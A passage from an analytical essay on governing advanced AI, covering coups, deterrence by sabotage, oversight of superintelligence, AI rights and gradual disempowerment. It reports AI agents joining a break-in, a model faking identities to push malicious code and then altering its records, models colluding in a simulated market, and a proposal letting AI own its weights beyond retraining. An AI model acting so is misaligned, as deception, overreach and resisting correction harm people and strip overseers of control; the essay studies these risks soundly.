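The result changes if companies buy those shares. Only 77% of the shares would then carry votes, and the American 52% would amount to 52 / 77 = 67.5% of the votes, more than two-thirds. The same would be true at the start, before the project had sold any, if unsold shares didn't count. In either case, only the rule that six founders must agree would restrain the United States, and MacAskill leaves that rule out of his draft treaty. Read literally, the draft could let the United States choose the AI's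 aims alone. He expects many of his details to be wrong, and a lawyer could correct this one easily.

Non-members are in good standing if they don't attack members or train models above 10^27 FLOP without permission. Half of their 10% of the shares would be divided equally between countries, and the other half by population. If every country took part, India would get about 0.9%, although it has more than a sixth of the world's people. A country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board.

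MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the US tries to take over. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and all the founders would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a government that seized a data centre during a run might get them anyway, unless the chips could protect them.

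The US might join a multinational project to get its allies' money, researchers and chip-making equipment. The Dutch, for example, could threaten to withhold ASML's machines. The threat would be more believable if governments expected an intelligence explosion, but MacAskill thinks American leaders probably won't expect one. He tentatively prefers this project to the alternatives but worries that bureaucracy and concentrated power could make it worse than well-regulated private development.

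### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI to companies and let investors worldwide buy shares. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes an American "AGI Corp" whose shareholders could include Chinese citizens and the Chinese government, perhaps with each country limited to 20% of the shares. The US government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it. There could be one such company or several. In a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", since people can already buy shares in some of the leading developers.

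Property law is better tested than any new treaty, and a rival who owns part of a project has less reason to sabotage it. The company could also start work without waiting for diplomats to negotiate. To make seizure harder, it could place data centres abroad and give a group of countries digital keys, so that its computers would run only while enough of those countries kept sending a signal.

Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they all had equal stakes in a national project and foreigners had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing share ownership, which is slightly more equal.

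That comparison works better for profits than for power. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and the public held the other 99%, all in the bottom class, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom would prefer to spread the votes widely too, but founders who want to keep control have a strong reason to resist.

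Foreign investors would also have to believe the US promise to respect foreign shareholders, and Beijing might not believe it after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026. Bostrom suggests writing such pledges into laws and treaties, but they would still bind the US only while somebody could enforce them. He also offers the model only for the period before full superintelligence.

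### How a small group could seize power

A few people inside any of these projects might also take over the project. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how the leaders of an AI project, a head of state or military officers could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, points out that today even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, and any of these people may refuse. AI systems that did this work would remove that check.

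Suppose a coup needs 200 people to cooperate, and each of them has a 2% chance of exposing the plot. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If AI systems replaced all but five of these people, that chance would rise to about 90%. These figures are only illustrative because real conspirators influence each other, but a plot that needs fewer people is generally less likely to be exposed. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same choice, so if one copy obeyed an illegal order, the others probably would too.

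Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. An AI workforce might be loyal to the head of an institution rather than to the law. Someone might give a model a secret loyalty during training that its other users don't notice. A few people might also have exclusive access to the strongest systems for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025) describes how a president might use these advantages to dismantle courts and elections gradually. Officers could take over the existing armed forces, or a company could build its own robot army. AI models with secret loyalties are especially worrying because an army might adopt one years before the person who secretly controls it makes use of it.

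*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests that developers could prevent their models from helping with coups, and that armies could buy AI from several suppliers so that no single developer could corrupt all of it. It also suggests that governments could use export controls to slow down autocracies and make credible promises to share the benefits of AI, which would give people less reason to grab power.

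Buying from several suppliers helps only if their models are independent. Three products built on the same underlying model could share its secret loyalty. A rule against helping with coups also requires someone to decide what counts as a coup, and a president who had cancelled an election would accuse the protesters of plotting one. Auditors could look for secret loyalties in the training data and the records of who changed it, but a project could defeat the audit by hiding those records.

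MacAskill wants his proposed international project to have a monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down without being overtaken, but a monopoly would also give the project's leaders exclusive access to the strongest systems. Split weights and kill switches would reduce the danger of one country misusing that access. They would do less to stop officials from six founding governments from conspiring to misuse it.

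### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country outside the leading project would threaten to disable it rather than wait to see who ends up controlling it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI and now leads AI development at Meta.

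They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a country's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it did and would put everyone in danger if it didn't. The threatened country would start with spying, then move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. It would then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling and power, then missile attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

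Hendrycks and colleagues argue that data centres would be hard to defend. Nobody can reliably protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. A rival could also sabotage it during construction or recruit an insider. They therefore think the AI superpowers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), with no treaty needed.

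#### What the threat changes

*Against racing to AGI* uses invented scores to compare racing with holding back, and these scores also help explain what deterrence could add. The paper first gives a country 4 points for racing alone and 2 if both countries race, then lowers these scores to 3 and 1 to account for the risks of racing and the doubts about a decisive lead.

| A country's choice | Its score if the rival holds back | Its score if the rival races |
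|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

*Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does. If p is the chance that the rival races, a country can expect 3 − 3p points from holding back and 3 − 2p from racing, so racing is better whenever p is above zero. The paper gives a partial answer, which is that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

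Suppose a threat of sabotage lowered the score for racing alone from 3 to 2. Racing would then be worth 2 − p, and a country would do better to hold back if it thought its rival was less than 50% likely to be racing. Deterrence could therefore help two countries that already partly trust each other, but it wouldn't be enough if each was convinced that the other was cheating.

#### Keeping the standoff stable

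Each side must know that the other is able and willing to attack, and which step comes next, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss these steps openly and agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and prepare better cyberattacks so that nobody needs to use missiles.

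Countries also need to tell whether a data centre is being used to build superintelligence or to serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a rival's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers guarantees built into the chips. A country could use them to assure others that its AI work wouldn't upset the balance of power, or at least wouldn't undermine their nuclear weapons.

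This is a lot to ask of rivals. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, since the automation of AI research has been gradual. OpenAI needed more than a week to link its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer. Officials could also mistake an accident caused by runaway agents for the start of sabotage.

#### Why it might fail

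*Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence could gain time but doubts that it would stay safe. If AI made data centres very hard to hack or spy on, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed the site was hosting a secret training run. Deterrence also works only if everyone believes in it, and in a crisis some leader may not.

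Like a compute cap, the standoff would weaken as algorithms and chips improved. Sabotage would also only delay a project, because its staff would keep their knowledge and a copy of the weights could survive on a drive elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the standoff shouldn't last for decades. While it lasts, they expect countries that want better AI to accept more transparency to lower the risk of an attack.

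The argument is more convincing as a warning than as a plan. A nuclear power would probably consider sabotage before it accepted permanent domination, so anyone who starts a national project should expect sabotage attempts. That risk also supports Forethought's advice to give outsiders real benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty. But threats alone seem unlikely to keep the peace through years of rapid technical change.

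#### A multi-sovereign version

In a multi-sovereign variant of MAIM, an international organisation and its member states would restrain each other. The organisation would hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and develop AI there. It could halt dangerous work by cutting off access to its computers. The member states could monitor the work and stop it themselves, through shared off-switches or, as a last resort, by acting alone.

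Under ordinary MAIM, two countries with equally good AI could still race to automate their factories and armies, because the faster one would gain power. Shared facilities would let members see and limit both how capable the AI was and what each member used it for. France, Britain and other countries behind the leaders could start such an organisation and try to bring in the United States and China later.

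Giving more countries the power to stop the work makes a wrongful stop more likely if each can act alone. Suppose ten countries each had an independent 5% chance a year of using an off-switch by mistake or as blackmail. If any one of them could stop the work, the chance of a wrongful stop would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40% a year. If three had to agree, it would be about 1%, but they would take longer to act in a real emergency. A few facilities holding most of the world's best chips would also be an obvious target for anyone planning a coup or a missile strike.

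The members would also need to understand what they were monitoring. Their inspectors could count the chips and confirm that the off-switch worked. But to know when to use it, they would have to judge, for example, whether the AI's design was for a better battery or for part of a weapon. They might have to ask another AI to assess a superintelligence's designs.

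## Governing when AI systems are more capable than their overseers

Officials who ask one AI to assess another's designs, and can't check the answer, have in effect handed over part of the decision. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers what would follow if governments did this openly and gave a superintelligent system limited public authority. The system would have one defined job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions would keep every other power, could suspend or dissolve the system's role, and would have to renew it periodically. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, because otherwise no constitution would help.

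Rost argues that even this cautious arrangement would break an unstated assumption behind theories of government. He calls it cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. A finance minister may know far more about bonds than a voter, but the voter could follow the minister's reasons with enough time and help. Auditors, courts and opposition parties depend on this because they have to understand a decision before they can object to it.

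### Six tests for a powerful institution

Rost sets six tests for any such authority and illustrates each with a different institution. He uses central banks mainly for accountability, but they are a good comparison for all six tests because they have real power, are unelected, and use models that few citizens can follow.

| Test | What it asks | A central bank | Rost's verdict on a superintelligent authority |
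|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | It publishes reasons that outside economists can dispute | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Legislators question its governor, and politicians choose the next one | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The legislature can rewrite its mandate | Depends on technical progress |
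| Non-domination | Can people prevent it from interfering with them arbitrarily? | Courts and legislators can restrain it | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | It sets monetary policy and leaves schools alone | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Could everyone else cope if it failed? | Finance ministries and other regulators could do some of its work | Fails, but better design might help |

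If the members of a compute treaty let an AI system close data centres that break the rules, and it closed one near Lyon, the French government would want to know why. The philosopher John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only if citizens can assess the reasons for using it. An AI's reasons may be opaque, meaning that nobody yet has the tools to read them, though engineers may solve that problem. They may also be incomprehensible, meaning that people could read every step and still not understand them.

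Rost gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it, with warnings about its limits. COMPAS was opaque because its maker claimed trade secrecy, but the statistics inside it were simple. A superintelligence would be valuable because it could reason in ways people can't.

France might settle for good results from the system, but those results would be hard to judge. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people act better on their own reasons, and people need only its track record to judge this. Yet nobody could say with confidence what would have happened if the Lyon site had stayed open, and the system might influence the figures people used to judge it.

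A central bank can keep its discussions secret and still be accountable, because it has to justify its decisions to legislators, and politicians can replace its governor. Rost's most original point is that such checks would no longer be independent of each other if an AI system were more capable than its overseers, because each check relies on overseers who can evaluate the system. If three independent checks each miss a bad decision 20% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they failed together whenever the overseers misunderstood the system, all three would miss it 20% of the time.

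Corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction, has a precedent in Rome's practice of giving one man emergency powers for up to six months. Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis within sixteen days and resigned, but he was no cleverer than the senators who expected him to resign. A superintelligence could be capable enough to escape the limits its overseers set. It might stay within them because it wanted to, which assumes that someone has solved alignment, or because its design prevented escape, which nobody has shown how to do at that level of capability. Rost leaves open the possibility that it would accept correction because it valued people's trust, but that seems unreliable because the system might one day not need their trust.

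The idea of non-domination comes from the political theorist Philip Pettit, who counts people as unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. The usual remedy is to reform the institution that holds the power, for example by adding a court of appeal. With AI systems more capable than their overseers, the power would come from the difference in ability, and a court of human judges would not reduce that difference.

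Subsidiarity and resilience raise more familiar problems. If the system did nearly everything better than parliaments, legislators would have a reason to give it more work each year. An emergency could also push it beyond its mandate, and a job like treaty compliance has no sharp boundary. Rost suggests a constitution that is hard to amend, crisis procedures agreed in advance, and independent judges to decide where the mandate ends.

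Those judges would need binding powers. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a draft EU law on the right to collective action, arguing that the matter was not the EU's business. The European Commission withdrew the draft, citing a lack of support among governments, but never accepted the objection. For resilience, Rost suggests using several systems that check each other, so that one failure doesn't bring down everything.

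### Whether the argument holds

This is one author's conceptual argument about a system that nobody has built, and its verdicts are judgements not based on data. An obvious objection is that the setup guarantees the result, because the tests come from democratic theory, which requires reasons that people can understand, and the system is by definition one that people can't follow. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, which a rigged set of tests would not do. This only partly answers the objection, because it shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions but not that any superintelligence could pass them.

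The failures are also harder to sort than the table suggests. A system fails on both accountability and legitimacy when the people it must justify itself to can't follow it, yet Rost files accountability under technical progress, a label he concedes may understate the problem. He also calls corrigibility the most important requirement, although it isn't among his four structural failures. The failure of four of the six tests is therefore no reason to be confident about the other two.

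Comparability may matter less where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, even if no person follows the whole argument. Inspectors could likewise go to Lyon and count the chips. But if the system had closed the site because it expected the research there to produce a weapon in two years, inspectors could not check that prediction by counting anything. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge the results. This seems right, but it would exclude much of the work governments would most want a superintelligence to do.

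### Agents, copies and successors

Even if governments never give a superintelligence an official role, they may have to deal with huge numbers of capable agents working for companies and private citizens. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines growth in spending with better chips and algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that lasted a decade, people could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one they can run today. Even without growth in spending, work that now takes $1 billion of computing would cost about $250,000 in six years. The trend may well slow, and newer models may each need more computing power, but it would still be risky to write a law that assumes only a few thousand agents.

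With this many agents, it is hard to say what a rule should apply to. About 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even if a court could suspend those 700, OpenAI could start 700 new copies of the same model within minutes. If the court suspended the model instead, the order would also cover the 500 or so copies that did not join the attack. It is also hard to say whether a rule should cover successor models, because an agent that helps train a better model may pass on its faults. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would already extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. A rule for agents would need a similar provision, along with a register of which model each agent runs on and who is responsible for it.

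### Agents that obey the law

Overseers who can't watch every step could try to design AI agents to follow the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and co-authors, under which AI agents would have a general duty to obey the law and would refuse illegal instructions even when following them would benefit their owners. The idea comes from the law of agency. An accountant who falsifies the books for an employer is still responsible for the fraud, so employers can't avoid the law by acting through other people.

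The proposal has the advantage that legislatures have already written most of the rules, and developers don't choose them. It would also have covered the July break-in, because entering Hugging Face's computers was unauthorised whatever OpenAI's test rewarded, so a law-abiding agent would have refused. A robot soldier built this way might refuse to help with an illegal coup, but not with one that a captured parliament had made legal.

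Human law doesn't fit AI agents well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI's speed or scale. Anyone may ask a city for public records, but if a million agents each asked once an hour, they would shut down the records office without breaking any rule. Many offences also require intent, which courts can't simply look for in a machine. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself. The more capable an agent is, the better it could follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose, as people already do when they exploit tax loopholes.

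Developers also can't yet make agents reliably law-abiding. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to look harmless. An overseer who relied on the records alone might have concluded that it had behaved well.

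### Duties and rights for AI

Under present law an AI agent is a thing, so any legal duty falls on the people or companies behind it. Fourie distinguishes two concepts that are often confused: legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, and legal agency, the ability to create or change them through one's own acts. A newborn has legal personhood but hardly any legal agency, while a company has both. He classes legal agency for an individual AI as controversial, but notes that a legislature could consider it without deciding whether machines have morals.

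*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that an AI with a legal status like a company's could sign contracts, own property and appear in court, with whatever rights and duties legislators chose to give it. Legal personhood for an AI may not require a new law. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a suggestion by legal scholars that someone could obtain it through a loophole, by putting the AI in charge of a limited liability company.

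*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) records the usual objection to making AI systems legal persons, which is that nobody knows how to punish them, so they would be "unaccountable". A developer could put a risky agent in a company with $1,000 in the bank and leave the victims to sue that company. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring insurance. Strict liability for developers, which Aguirre proposes, would be simpler because it needs no new legal persons.

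Others want rights for AI mainly to keep people safe. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 for basic private-law rights, such as owning property and making enforceable contracts. An AI that expects people to switch it off has a reason to act against them first, and people who fear this have a reason to switch it off. If the two sides could trade, each would lose the benefits of trading by starting a fight. Trade on a small scale might already be useful. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* cites a proposal by Greenblatt and Fish to offer models such as Claude payment in safety-related negotiations. The proposal works only if the developer can be trusted to pay.

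*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further. It proposes that AI systems own their weights and the computing power they need to exist, as inalienably as people own their bodies. It argues that they would then have a selfish reason to support the legal order, which would also protect them from each other. But nobody could lawfully retrain or delete an AI that owned its weights, which would remove the main way to correct mistakes. The paper also leaves open how to count agents that can copy themselves, which determines how many owners there would be.

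*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to keep both AI rights and an off-switch by weighing an AI's rights against safety and giving it due process. Systems that nobody could align probably wouldn't qualify for natural personhood, so the law wouldn't prevent people from fitting them with an off-switch. These systems are hard to identify, since a deceptive one would try to look alignable. The paper acknowledges that refusing systems this status might also make them more hostile.

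Limited rights to payment seem worth trying, because a developer can grant them to one model and withdraw them later. Ownership of weights seems premature. The case for trading with AI systems weakens as they become more capable, because a system that could easily take what it wanted would gain less from a bargain.

### Rules with automatic sanctions

If agents can own money, they can be fined, and software could issue the fines as fast as the agents act. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that checking agents one at a time is not enough, because agents that look harmless alone can start to collude when they interact repeatedly. They propose a "governance graph", a public, machine-readable set of rules that lists the states an agent can be in (such as active, warned, fined or suspended), the evidence that moves it from one state to another, and how it can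 return to good standing.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion experiment, tested such rules in a simulated market. Two language models each ran a firm and decided how much of two products to make. They could not talk to each other. Each firm could make one product more cheaply, so both could raise profits by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. In a second version, the prompt forbade this. In a third, a program that used no language model monitored output and market shares, issued warnings, fined firms 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and suspended repeat offenders. The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs, with 90 runs of each version.

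| Rule against dividing the market | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Automatic sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Sanctions helped in all six combinations of models. The reason is simple deterrence, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express as a condition:

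chance of detection × penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

If collusion earns an agent $100 and the program catches it half the time, a penalty of $200 is enough to offset the expected gain. The penalty would have to be $10,000 for an agent that hid well enough to cut its chance of being caught to 1%. The rules are attractive because they don't require agents to have good intentions, but they do require detection, which a more capable agent would be better at avoiding.

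The results are promising but narrower than the table suggests. The program punished concentration and specialisation, and the collusion score measures the same two things, so the models may partly have learned to look competitive. The models also received an update on their legal status every round, and the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of these updates from that of the fines. The program didn't fully deter violations either, as it took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms is a major simplification. Above all, people designed these rules for models weaker than themselves, and nobody has tested what a superintelligence would do with a published list of the signs it must avoid showing.

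Real agents already meet in places with far fewer rules. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a system that lets people run agents that find and deal with each other across the internet. More than 770,000 agents had registered on its social network, Moltbook, though only about 12% were active during one study. The paper checks the ecosystem for 64 functions that a lasting society needs, according to a scheme by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The ecosystem had at most 19% of them, mostly technical infrastructure, and no working links between its institutions.

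The percentage isn't very meaningful because it depends on one author's reading of a scheme made for human societies. The gap it measures is easier to confirm, since somebody uploaded 1,184 malicious add-ons to the agents' shared library and no institution had clear authority over all the agents that might install them.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies even if markets were well run and AI agents obeyed the rules and did not seek power.

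People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence simply because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think that this second kind of influence does more than most people realise, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. As AI systems replaced people in these roles, it would fade:

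- Companies that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster ones that didn't.
- Governments that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate or please their citizens. Some oil states already depend little on their taxpayers, and AI police could also make protest ineffective.
- An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

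These changes would reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation could pay for lobbying and advertising to promote more of it. In the milder version of the scenario, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so people struggle to buy necessities even though the economy is rich.

Rules for individual systems would miss all this. The Lisbon company's hiring tool could meet every duty in the EU's AI Act, rank applicants fairly and let a personnel officer overrule it, while employers advertised fewer jobs each year because AI agents did the work, and there would be no incident to report. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this kind of loss of control as having no single agent or event behind it. Much of the response would have to deal with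 how society uses AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

The evidence for the scenario is mostly argument and historical analogy. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a similar process in which governments focus on visible crises and lose the staff who could plan ahead. In the simulation, human capacity falls too low to recover in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These timelines mean little because a single author chose the equations, but the simulation illustrates how a safeguard that needs skilled people can fail as their numbers fall.

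*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they also assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Chip factories and power grids need a fairly stable society, and mass unemployment could bring strikes, a hostile government or war long before people became powerless. That would not be a good outcome, but it would interrupt the process.

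Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would notice and stop the process, because each step would bring real benefits and anyone who resisted would fall behind. They want governments to track warning signs, including AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Tracking these signs seems useful even to someone who finds the full scenario unlikely, because the statistics would cost little to collect and would show early whether it was happening. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

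### Income if labour loses its value

Workers receive about 60% of American national income, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and most people buy what they need with wages. In one model they describe, wages first rise as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe from a later collapse.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers get 60. AI triples output to 300, but labour's share falls to 10%, so workers get 30. Restoring their old income would take 30 units, or 11% of the 270 that go to owners of capital. Restoring their old 60% share would take 150 units, or 56% of the 270. It would therefore be quite cheap to keep workers from becoming poorer, but preserving their relative economic power would cost five times as much.

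A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. But people who depended on that payment would also depend on the officials who set it, at a time when the state needed its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since it solves an economic problem by relying more on politics. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it has earned a lot from oil and remains a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its people still work and pay taxes.

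Giving people shares in AI companies or in a public investment fund would make them less dependent on the government's annual budget. A parliament could still confiscate the shares, and poor owners might sell them early, so a constitutionally protected fund whose shares can't be sold looks safer. It would have to start while workers still had the bargaining power to demand it. Giving AI systems property rights would work against this, because income paid to agents that own themselves would belong to neither workers nor shareholders.

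### AI that helps people oversee AI

The most hopeful reply to Rost and to Kulveit and colleagues is that AI could make the overseers more capable too. A member of parliament with two assistants can't read a 2,000-page bill over a weekend. With good AI advisers, she could find out by Monday who would gain from each clause and which claims had no evidence. A citizen could get the same help with a tax decision or a planning appeal. People could oversee a superintelligence without matching its abilities if systems they trusted could explain its decisions and find its mistakes.

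Part of this works today, since OpenAI uses AI monitors to read its agents' written reasoning. Rost notes that, in research, weaker supervisors have partly overseen stronger models. Overseers can also test a monitor by planting violations and counting how many it finds.

That method tests only for faults that people, or AI systems they trust, know how to plant. A monitor could catch 99% of those and still miss a kind of deception that nobody had imagined. The monitors would also have to be independent, because an adviser or auditor built on the model under review could share its blind spots. Governments could require monitors from different developers, trained on different data, and keep them independent of any company that profits from the result.

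Even honest AI advisers could weaken human judgement. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A minister who accepted that advice every day for ten years might lose the ability to question it. Advisers would help more if they set out the strongest case on each side instead of giving a single recommendation, though busy ministers would probably prefer the recommendation.

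Sahoo would reserve certain important decisions for human deliberation, because he thinks people lose the skill if they don't use it, and would protect the budgets of institutions that plan for the long term. AI could still supply information and trace consequences. He accepts that this would be slower and more wasteful. That is a serious drawback when countries compete, because one that debated a military or economic decision for a month might lose to one that let an AI decide in a minute. Rival governments would therefore probably have to agree on which decisions to reserve and find a way to tell whether a person had really made them.
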